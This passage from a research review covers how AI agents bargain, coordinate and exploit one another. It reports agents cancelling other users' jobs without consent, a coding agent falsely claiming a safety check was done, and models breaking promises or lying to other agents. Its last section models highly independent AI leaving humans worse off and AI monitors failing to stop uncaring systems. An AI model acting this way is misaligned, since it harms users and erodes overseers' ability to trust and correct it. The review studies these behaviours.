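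When a beneficial deal was possible, the models reached one in 86–98% of cases, depending on the model and its role. These rates are less impressive than they look, because there was usually plenty of room for a deal. Among the Craigslist items for which a beneficial deal was possible, the buyer's limit exceeded the seller's by an average of about a third of the advertised price. For these items, a simple rule of setting the price at the highest cost a seller could have, and trading whenever the buyer was willing to pay it, would have closed 89% of the beneficial deals and captured 98% of the gains. The study also counted only deals, so it does not give the share of the gains that the models realised.

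The models differed much more in how they divided the gains. The table shows each model's average share when it reached a deal.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% |

Sellers had the advantage of naming the first price. OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost and then made large concessions. It had the highest deal rate as both seller and buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and got the smallest share, yet it also made the fewest deals.

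Some agents accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal, even though their prompts explicitly prohibited this. When no mutually beneficial price existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. A voluntary market therefore does not guarantee that every user gains if their agent can be persuaded to accept a price beyond its limit.

More traders did not produce the efficiency that theory predicts. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) recreated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Any agent could post an offer or accept the best one available, and each could trade once per round for five rounds. The table compares the first round with the last. Price dispersion measures how far prices strayed from the competitive price of $2, as a percentage of that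 price.

| Traders | Share of gains realised, first and last round | Price dispersion, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79%, 91% | 28%, 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83%, 72% | 25%, 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47%, 67% | 20%, 16% |
| Smith's human traders | Not given | 12%, 4% |

The agents mostly improved on one another's offers by a single cent. GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed, and many rounds ended before then. A longer time limit might have produced more trades. Since the human traders also had private valuations, private information alone does not explain why the models' prices converged poorly.

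### Marketplaces with many choices

Buyers often need to find out what sellers offer as well as agree on a price. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each assistant had to search and ask questions to find a business that offered everything its customer wanted at a low price.

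When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With a realistic search, all models did worse, although the stronger ones still beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

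The assistants also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave it a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. These scores cover only the customers, so a lower price raises them even if it merely moves money from a business to a customer. They therefore do not measure the share of the joint gains that the market realised.

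Businesses in this market could make claims that nobody checked. False awards and invented reviews won more payments from some of the weaker models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Verification may not fully solve the problem. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets in which a seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic might. Human markets consistently became more efficient when buyers could verify what they received, but markets of AI agents did not. The agents' prices were often much lower than people's, and buyers almost always got most of the gain. Markets were most efficient when sellers were instructed to care about buyers as well as themselves.

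### Trading for real users

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent traded real goods on behalf of each of them without further human input. Each participant had a budget of $100. Anthropic ran four copies of the market and carried out the 186 deals from one of them, which were worth just over $4,000.

That figure is the total paid, not the gain from trade, which depends on how much more the buyers valued the items than the sellers did. Anthropic did not measure what share of the available gains the trades achieved. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One participant received a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which shows that an agent can also misjudge how much its own user values an item.

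In two of the markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12. They are transfers between users, but Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, which may have added to the total gain.

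The users did not seem to notice, and they rated the fairness of deals made by the two models almost identically. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had requested.

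## Agent teams compared with a single coordinator

Agents can miss joint gains even when they are free to share everything they know. To measure how much they miss, researchers give the same tasks and resources to a team and, separately, to a coordinator, a single agent that handles everything. If the coordinator achieves more, the team missed a feasible outcome.

In theory, a team can do at least as well as a single coordinator, because its members could send all their information to one agent and follow its plan. Superadditivity rests on a similar assumption, that a merged coalition can still carry out the plans its parts had before merging. In practice, sending messages takes effort, messages can arrive too late, and each agent has instructions from its own user.

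Paliskara and colleagues ran this comparison in 77 scenarios, with as many as five models in each. Two were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 called sol and terra, and the fifth was Qwen3.8-max. The users share a computing budget in 25 scenarios, a queue for merging code in 3, a clinic's calendar in 24, and a group order or booking in 25. The researchers tested the coordinator, a team whose agents could message one another, and a team whose agents could not. They usually repeated each scenario 20 times.

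### A shared computing budget

In one scenario, four researchers have overnight jobs that would use 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has 40 routine checks and tells his agent to drop as many as it needs to. Rosa's large job can wait until Friday.

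All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervened, they would use up the budget in a little over five hours, and almost none would finish because most need fifteen. Running all of Nadia's jobs and the first five of Viktor's would take 99 million tokens, but only if somebody stopped the rest early.

The Opus 5 teams mentioned earlier could exchange messages. They achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 7% for silent teams and 64% for the coordinator. With Sonnet 5, teams that could exchange messages achieved 12%, compared with 2% for silent teams and 32% for the coordinator. For both models, messages closed less than half of the gap between silent teams and the coordinator.

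Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Low participation, late starts and spending on jobs that never finished all correlated with lower scores, but the correlations do not show how much each contributed.

The coordinator also had more authority, although the system let any agent cancel any job. It worked for all four users, so it could cancel any of their jobs without overstepping, while an agent working for one user should ask before cancelling another user's job. Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, while GPT and Qwen agents did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. A Claude model judged consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

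Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it just gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless Claude teams at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, the teams outscored the coordinator in scenarios with four and eight users but not in those with sixteen.

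This result is strong evidence that separate agents could reach outcomes that the leaderless teams missed. It doesn't show that a team with a lead is better than a coordinator, because their instructions differed. Every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone".

The score measures only total value, not whether every user would have accepted those outcomes. The instructions to rank by value described giving a user nothing as a normal result. Rosa had already agreed to wait, but Viktor wanted all ten runs that night and might have preferred the leaderless team.

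### A queue for merging code

Teams also set poor priorities when four users each wanted a code change merged before a release deadline. Every change had to pass automated tests, and the agents shared one or two test machines, too few to test all four changes in time. Averaged over three scenarios, teams using Opus 5 merged changes worth 81% of the achievable value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. With Sonnet 5, the averages were 78% for teams and 93% for the coordinator.

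When the coordinator merged two changes, it merged the more valuable one first in 97–100% of cases. Teams did so in 19–49% of cases, below the 50% expected from a random order.

The teams reached 97% with both models when they had a lead, knew the release manager's order of priority and dropped the lowest-ranked change at the start. But in the hardest scenario, which had a single test machine, adding a lead without further guidance lowered the score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Opus 5 agents that knew the priority order scored 97% in that scenario without a lead.

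The teams that beat the coordinator had better information, because it never saw that order. These versions also had only about five runs per scenario.

### A fully booked clinic

In the clinic scenarios, patients with urgent problems called a fully booked clinic over a morning. To fit one in, an agent had to take a routine patient's slot, then rebook and notify that patient. An attempt succeeded only if the urgent patient got an appointment before the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one. In a team, each of the 17 to 52 callers had their own agent, while the single coordinator took every call.

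In half of the scenarios, a single call contained all the facts that made a case urgent, and in the other half those facts were spread across two to five calls. The table gives the success rates of the coordinator and the teams that could exchange messages.

| Model | One call: team | One call: coordinator | Scattered: team | Scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 83% | 70% | 85% |
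| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 89% | 45% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 97% | 57% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 83% | 92% | 68% | 76% |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, the gap was small when one call contained all the facts, so most of their difficulty came from combining scattered facts. Opus 5 teams trailed by 12 to 14 points whether the facts were scattered or in one call. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent knew every relevant fact by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient on a later day to avoid displacing a routine patient. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered an alternative such as a waiting list or self-care advice.

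Direct messages between agents mostly didn't help. Teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it for every model except GPT-5.6-terra, and clearly better for Opus 5 (81% versus 70%). Both kinds of team could read and write shared patient notes, so agents could pass on facts even without messaging.

Paliskara and colleagues also gave the Claude teams three instructions: offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, act on information that comes through another caller, and book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the teams' success rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which did not get these instructions, scored 84% and 74%.

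The instruction about same-day appointments is more about how to treat a patient than how to work with other agents. For Opus 5, changing the instructions that accompanied it made little difference. Much of that model's shortfall therefore probably came from reluctance to displace routine patients, though the experiment doesn't show why separate agents were more reluctant than a coordinator.

### Group orders and late messages

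In the remaining scenarios, the assistants of 4, 8 or 16 people arrange a group food order, restaurant reservation or trip. One person makes a special request, such as ordering just a side dish or offering to cover part of the others' costs. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the talking teams did, and silent teams rarely honoured it.

Agents in teams often placed an order or booking before they had seen the request sent to them. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but that agent had seen the request before acting in only 47–67% of runs. The team honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the agent had seen it, and 19–36% of the time when it had not.

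To test possible fixes, the researchers reran episodes in which Claude teams had ignored the request. Unchanged reruns succeeded 46% of the time with Opus 5 and 30% with Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead place the order did no better than rerunning the episodes unchanged. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rates to 73% and 62%. Only the increase over the unchanged reruns can be attributed to that fix.

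### Programming in pairs

Agents also coordinate poorly when they have no competing users to serve. The latest version of *CooperBench* contains 652 programming tasks in which each agent adds a feature to the same software. The agents can exchange messages but work on separate copies of the code, and their changes must fit together and pass tests. In an earlier version of *CooperBench*, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features.

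*CooperBench* reports that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints as pairs of agents, which solved three out of ten. This suggests that the tasks are not unreasonably hard for partners who work in separate copies of the code, even though they lack a single agent's view of all the changes. Lack of programming skill does not fully explain the agents' failures either, because pairs of the best models still failed about half the time when each agent could write its own feature alone.

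On a set of 46 tasks, success also fell with team size, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each additional agent brings an additional feature, because more features have to work. But if every feature had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The observed decline is steeper, though the sample is small.

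Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but allowing messages did not significantly raise the success rate. Messaging did make agents less likely to edit the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% of runs had such conflicts, compared with 52% otherwise. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so their features were incompatible.

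The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the main cause of each. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to keep a promise, and in 26% the agents communicated poorly, for instance by leaving a question unanswered. One agent promised a safety check and reported that it was finished, but never included it. Its partner could not see the code and had to take its word. The researchers suggest that agents exchange excerpts of code that a partner can check.

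### Which tasks benefit from a team

Some tasks benefit from several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. Depending on the team, the agents worked independently, took direction from an orchestrator, debated as equals, or took direction from an orchestrator while also talking directly to each other. The study covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and set-up, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

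The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored, as a percentage of that rate.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Orchestrated team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
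| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

The average across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, so the study does not support adding agents by default. The extremes are easier to explain. In a financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. A team split this into three jobs, two of them unnecessary, and used up its budget on messages.

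Kim and colleagues conclude that a team helps when the task divides into parts that agents can do in parallel, and hurts when each step depends on the one before. This fits the examples well, but their statistical model did not directly measure how easily a task divides, so the conclusion rests mainly on comparing a few benchmarks and reading records of the runs.

They also find that adding agents tends to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room for improvement but the coordination overhead remains. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this rule held for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, the orchestrated teams' results on Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp-Plus show that a team doesn't always help when a single agent's score is low.

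Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but part of the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble one another, so the researchers ran a stricter test that allows for this. In that test, the single agent's score still predicted performance, but that mostly means that agents do better on easier tasks. The test did not confirm the relevant effect, that additional agents help less when the single agent's score is high.

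*TeamBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about single agents that struggle and those that do well. It is not fully independent support, because Yubin Kim, the lead author of the scaling study, also worked on the project that produced it. In its 40 sessions with people, human teams spent more effort tracking down information that other members held, while people who worked with agents often slipped into quick approval.

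The evidence on how the number of tools, such as search engines and file editors, affects agent teams is mixed. Kim and colleagues report that coordination overhead hurts performance more on tasks with many tools. Yet debating teams scored 6% higher than the single agent on Workbench, which had 16 tools, the most of any benchmark. Orchestrated teams did much worse on Terminal-Bench, which had only two.

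The study's statistical model picked the best set-up for 87% of the combinations that the researchers had held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, and the model was poor at predicting actual scores on a benchmark it had not been fitted to. It is therefore more useful for choosing a set-up for familiar kinds of task than for new ones.

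### Searching for software flaws

Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide among agents, since one agent's failure to spot a flaw doesn't spoil another's work. In Anthropic's experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine, and the agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens.

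Anthropic compared the communicating group with independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The communicating group found about 13 times as many flaws with about 4 times as many tokens.

But the group could search anywhere, while Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories. About half of the group's findings were outside those directories. Within them, Anthropic judged that the group and the independent agents used a comparable number of tokens per finding. Much of the group's advantage may therefore come from the freedom to look where flaws were easier to find. A fairer test of communication would give independent agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens.

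The two methods together found 275 flaws but had only 12 in common, so the communicating group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anthropic reports that agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which suggests that communication may have helped. However, both methods used many agents, so the experiment doesn't show how a group compares with a single coordinator.

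### Building shared software

Coordination matters more when agents build on one another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared store of code and 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. The games were poor with every model. They did not run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were hard to understand.

The groups still differed in how they worked. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files but often abandoned changes that conflicted. The share of their changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the groups grew. In groups of 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and left most of them open. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

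A high share of merged changes doesn't mean that a group makes a better product, and Anthropic reports no single-agent version for comparison. Prompts that assigned roles or appointed one agent as chief executive made little difference. A lead helped a great deal with the shared computing budget, though, possibly because ranking a fixed list of jobs is easier than designing a game. Anthropic says current models show poor taste in game design.

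### Facts spread across a group

Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment tests whether a group can combine what its members know. Four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts they all have favour the worse option, but each agent also has facts the others lack, and these show that the other option is better. For example, all four might know that candidate A has more experience, while each knows a different serious problem with A. For comparison, a single agent receives all the facts and decides.

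Single agents chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 runs, but groups of the other models managed only 17–36%. The agents either didn't mention information that only they had or didn't insist on it once the others seemed to agree on a choice. They had a common goal and no reason to hide anything, so this failure differs from the bargaining problems caused by private information.

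### Other differences between teams and coordinators

In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, the coordinator is unlikely to have scored higher because it used more computing. Running each scenario once in the three environments they plan to release, which exclude the merge queue, took about 5.4 billion tokens across all set-ups. Talking teams of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion of those tokens, more than all the other set-ups combined, and still did worse than the coordinator.

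The comparison is less clear in Kim and colleagues' study. They state that they gave single agents and teams equal reasoning budgets, but they also report that teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns and achieved less per token. If teams did use more computing, their losses on PlanCraft are even more striking, and the extra computing may explain part of their gain on Finance Agent.

A coordinator also starts with all the users' requests in one place. This makes it a good test of what was feasible, but its lead over a team has several causes. In a team, agents have to pass information to each other, no one has the authority to set priorities, and each agent favors its own user. The hidden-profile experiment isolates the effect of having to pass on information better than the other experiments do, because all its agents have the same goal.

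The results also depend on when the researchers ran the experiments. Kim and colleagues' main comparison included nine models, and the strongest from OpenAI and Anthropic were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The same two models produced the 25% success rate in *CooperBench*. The hidden-profile results suggest that newer models can improve sharply, although other recent models in that experiment did not. Paliskara and colleagues still found large gaps in their scenarios with the newer Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

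Users may not be able to share a coordinator. Researchers in one laboratory could let a single agent manage their budget, but a buyer and a seller would each have to trust that agent with their price limits. If they refuse, a rule such as the one that stops agents from ordering before they read their messages may be more practical, because it improves the result and lets each user keep a separate agent.

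## Exploitation and collusion

Agents can make and carry out an agreement that leaves somebody worse off. Suppose three agents would each get 5 if they never interacted, but agents 1 and 2 make a deal in which agent 3 has no say.

| Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic interaction | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Collusion | 7 | 7 | 1 |

In the parasitic interaction, agent 2 ends up worse off than it would have been alone. An exploited agent gains, but in this example it gets only 1 of the 5 units the deal creates. In collusion, both parties to the deal gain and agent 3 loses.

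### Why a host stays

A parasitic interaction, the plus-and-minus row of the ecological table near the start, can raise or lower the total payoff. In the example, agent 1 gains 4 units and agent 2, the host, loses 2, so the total rises by 2. If agent 1 transferred 3 units to agent 2, both would beat their baselines. The interaction is parasitic only because nothing requires agent 1 to do this.

Now suppose that, from a baseline of 5 each, agent 1 gains 1 and agent 2 loses 4. They have 7 units between them, so no payment can bring both back to 5. Agent 2 could pay agent 1 two units to stop, leaving them with 7 and 3. Both prefer this to 6 and 1, but agent 2 is still below its baseline.

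An agent will not accept less than its solo baseline if it can leave without losing anything, knows what it will get by staying, and picks the better option. Except in cases of bad luck, a parasitic interaction therefore needs a host that cannot leave, is deceived, or makes a mistake.

These conditions often combine. Suppose agent 2 can earn 5 alone, but spends 4 adapting its software to agent 1's system because agent 1 has promised it 10. Agent 1 then offers only 7. Agent 2 accepts because it nets 7 − 4 = 3, compared with 5 − 4 = 1 if it leaves. It could have earned the full 5 by leaving before it adapted its software, but it trusted the promise then.

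Language models do break such promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents planned privately, announced what they would do and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude never did in one game but did 62% of the time in another, while Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had usually written the deviation into their private plans.

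A broken announcement doesn't always hurt anyone. In one game, five diners split a bill. Each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all would do better if everyone ordered a cheap one. Groups of Llama agents usually announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which earned them 2.99 points each. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often but ordered expensive meals, and earned 2.00.

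The harm came when Shi and colleagues mixed different models. Payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth because some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. The agents that lost out may have been deceived, or they may have misjudged how another model treated announcements. The gaps show that some agents did worse than others, but not that they fell below their solo baselines.

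Training can also teach an agent to deceive. In a game from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), two agents divide ten coins, and the one with the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors values each coin more. An agent trained by reinforcement learning lied about which hand beats which to claim the higher value per coin. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS 120B both believed the lie and accepted the agent's proposal. These are single conversations, so they show that the lie can work but not how often it does. Both models could have caught it from general knowledge, so they were mistaken as well as deceived.

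Newer models seem harder to fool. Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could catch the liar, but Anthropic didn't tell the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying rose across tests, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

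A host can also err without any deception, as when GPT-4.1 sold goods below its own price limit in the bargaining experiments described earlier.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent can also take most of the gain from a partner that understands its own payoffs. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012), the agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma for an indefinite number of rounds. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

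Press and Dyson found strategies that fix a ratio between the two agents' gains over mutual defection, whatever the partner does. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. One such strategy looks like this:

| Previous round | Payoffs (extortioner, partner) | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
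|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | (3, 3) | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | (0, 5) | 13/26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | (5, 0) | 7/26 |
| Both defected | (1, 1) | 0 |

We can see why this fixes the ratio by scoring the extortioner's cooperation as 1 and its defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, the score falls from 1 to an average of 22/26, a change of −4/26. In the other three cases, the average changes are −13/26, +7/26 and 0. Over many rounds, the changes must average out to zero because the score always stays between 0 and 1.

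Each player's gain is its payoff minus 1. The extortioner's gain minus three times the partner's is −4, −13, +7 and 0 in the four cases. These values are 26 times the changes in cooperation, which average zero, so they average zero too. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the partner's.

The partner does best by always cooperating, and the extortioner then cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. The extortioner averages 41/11 (about 3.73) per round, and the partner averages 21/11 (about 1.91). Their combined payoff of about 5.64 is less than the 6 from mutual cooperation but far more than the 2 from mutual defection.

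The partner earns 1.91, which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so by that standard it is exploited but the interaction is not parasitic. The interaction becomes parasitic if the partner could earn 2 alone but cannot leave. If the partner can leave, the extortioner has to offer at least 2, which limits the extortion factor to about 2.67.

A partner that cannot leave can still refuse to cooperate. This lowers the partner's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might respond with a better offer. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and is no longer watching, refusing just leaves the partner with less.

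A laboratory experiment fits this account. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired people with computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have under mutual cooperation. People have little reason to punish a program they expect never to change.

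### What happens when extortioners meet

Extortioners do badly against each other. The strategy in the table never cooperates after mutual defection, so two extortioners eventually defect in every round and get 1 each. Adami and Hintze (2012) conclude in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that extortion is not evolutionarily stable. In a population of extortioners with a factor of 3, a newcomer that always cooperates gets 1.91 while the extortioners get 1 from each other, so cooperators spread.

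Adami and Hintze also study a related strategy that holds its partner's payoff at 2. It gets about 2.45 against a partner that repeats its last action after a good result and switches after a bad one. But such partners get 3 when they play each other, and in the simulations they always drove the other strategy to extinction, even when they started as a tenth of the population.

The same pattern appeared in a tournament that Freeman Dyson discusses in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012). An extortionate strategy won many matches but had a low total score, while a generous one won few matches but had a high total score.

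The evolutionary argument has an exception for strategies that can recognise their own kind, because they can cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. Adami and Hintze calculate that a version of their strategy with this ability would displace agents that always defect if it began with more than 20% of the population. They expect the advantage to be brief, because other strategies would evolve to copy or counter the recognition signal. Copies of one AI model might recognise each other more easily than animals do, but this research does not test that.

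The argument also does little to help an agent that has already met an extortioner, because it is about which strategies become common over time. The outcome between two particular agents depends on how they learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks on Prisoner's Dilemma games of 100 rounds. They first trained an agent against many fixed strategies until it could work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt.

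When Weis and colleagues trained two of these extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative. Each rewarded the other for cooperating and learned from the rewards it received. Two extortioners with fixed strategies would have ended up defecting.

Agents also learned to cooperate without this staged training, as long as half of their games were against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. If they trained only against another learner, or if the researchers told them who they were facing, they ended in mutual defection. Cooperation therefore depended on agents having to work out who their opponent was. The experiment used one simple game with two players in equal positions, so neither could overpower the other.

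### Humans and far more capable AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, drops the assumption of equal players. Mohseni asks whether mutual dependence could keep humans better off than they were before AI, and models humans and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources.

Before AI, humans have all the resources and a solo baseline payoff of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. In one of the paper's illustrations, AI triples the productivity of resources in human hands, so humans with a share x get 1 − e^(−3x). They then need only a third of the resources to match their baseline.

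The AI's output is proportional to its own share. It also depends on human labour and infrastructure, which need at least 5% of the resources. If humans get less than that, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction of its normal level, and Mohseni calls this fraction the AI's independence. An AI with an independence of 80% has a solo baseline of 80% of the maximum output, which it can produce by taking all the resources.

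If bargaining fails, the AI gets its solo baseline, but humans lose half of what they had before AI and are left with 0.32. Mohseni calls this loss the cost of conflict. It does not require a war, since an AI that outbids humans for land and energy could have the same effect. Humans therefore prefer any deal that gives them more than about 13% of the resources to no deal. For an AI that cares nothing about humans, the possibilities are:

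| AI's independence | Most it would give humans | Shares both sides prefer to no deal | Can humans beat their baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% to 50% | Yes, with more than 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 13% to 20% | No |
| 90% | 10% | None | No |

At an independence of 50%, both sides can gain, but whether humans do depends on their bargaining power. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them little more than 13%. At 80%, every deal that both sides would accept is parasitic. Such a deal is peaceful and voluntary, but it leaves humans worse off than before AI, and they accept it only because the alternative is even worse. At 90%, the AI will not offer humans enough to make a deal worthwhile, so the two sides do not agree.

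Humans have more leverage if they can reduce the AI's output in a conflict. Suppose the AI's independence is 80%, meaning it could produce 80% of its maximum output if humans did not exist, and a failed agreement would reduce its output by a fifth of that maximum. It would then get 60% without a deal, so it would give up as much as 40% of the resources to reach one. Humans could get more than the third they need, but the AI, rather than humans, would then be below its baseline of 80%.

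### Which assumptions matter

Nothing in the table depends on the AI's capability, defined in the model as how much it can produce per unit of resources. An AI that became a thousand times more productive at the same level of independence would offer humans the same share. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will be more independent and that the costs humans can impose will shrink relative to its output. Mutual benefit becomes unstable as capability grows because of these assumptions, which are not derived in the model.

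The conclusion that humans end up below their baseline also assumes that conflict would harm them. If the AI left humans alone after a failed negotiation, they would keep what they had before, and the AI could be completely independent without making them worse off.

An AI that cares about humans might leave them enough even when it doesn't need them. In the model, the AI places a weight between 0 and 1 on the human payoff. To leave humans enough, a fully independent AI with nearly all the bargaining power needs a weight above about 0.48 if its capability is 1 and above about 0.99 if its capability is 100. The required weight approaches 1 only if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI, relative to their value to humans. In simulations of cases with high independence, bargaining power and cost of conflict, the median required weight was 0.98 under this assumption and 0.51 without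 it. The exact numbers depend on the units of the two payoffs.

Competition among AI systems could erode such care. Suppose caring systems leave humans 10% of their resources, uncaring ones leave nothing, and systems that keep more grow faster. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and take 30% of their resources, the expected penalty of 15% outweighs the 10% they gain by leaving humans nothing, so uncaring systems die out if they start out rare. If monitors catch only 30% of them, the penalty is 9% and uncaring systems spread. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, uncaring systems would take over even in the 15% case once they made up more than a third of the population, because too few honest monitors would remain.

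### The case for lasting mutual benefit

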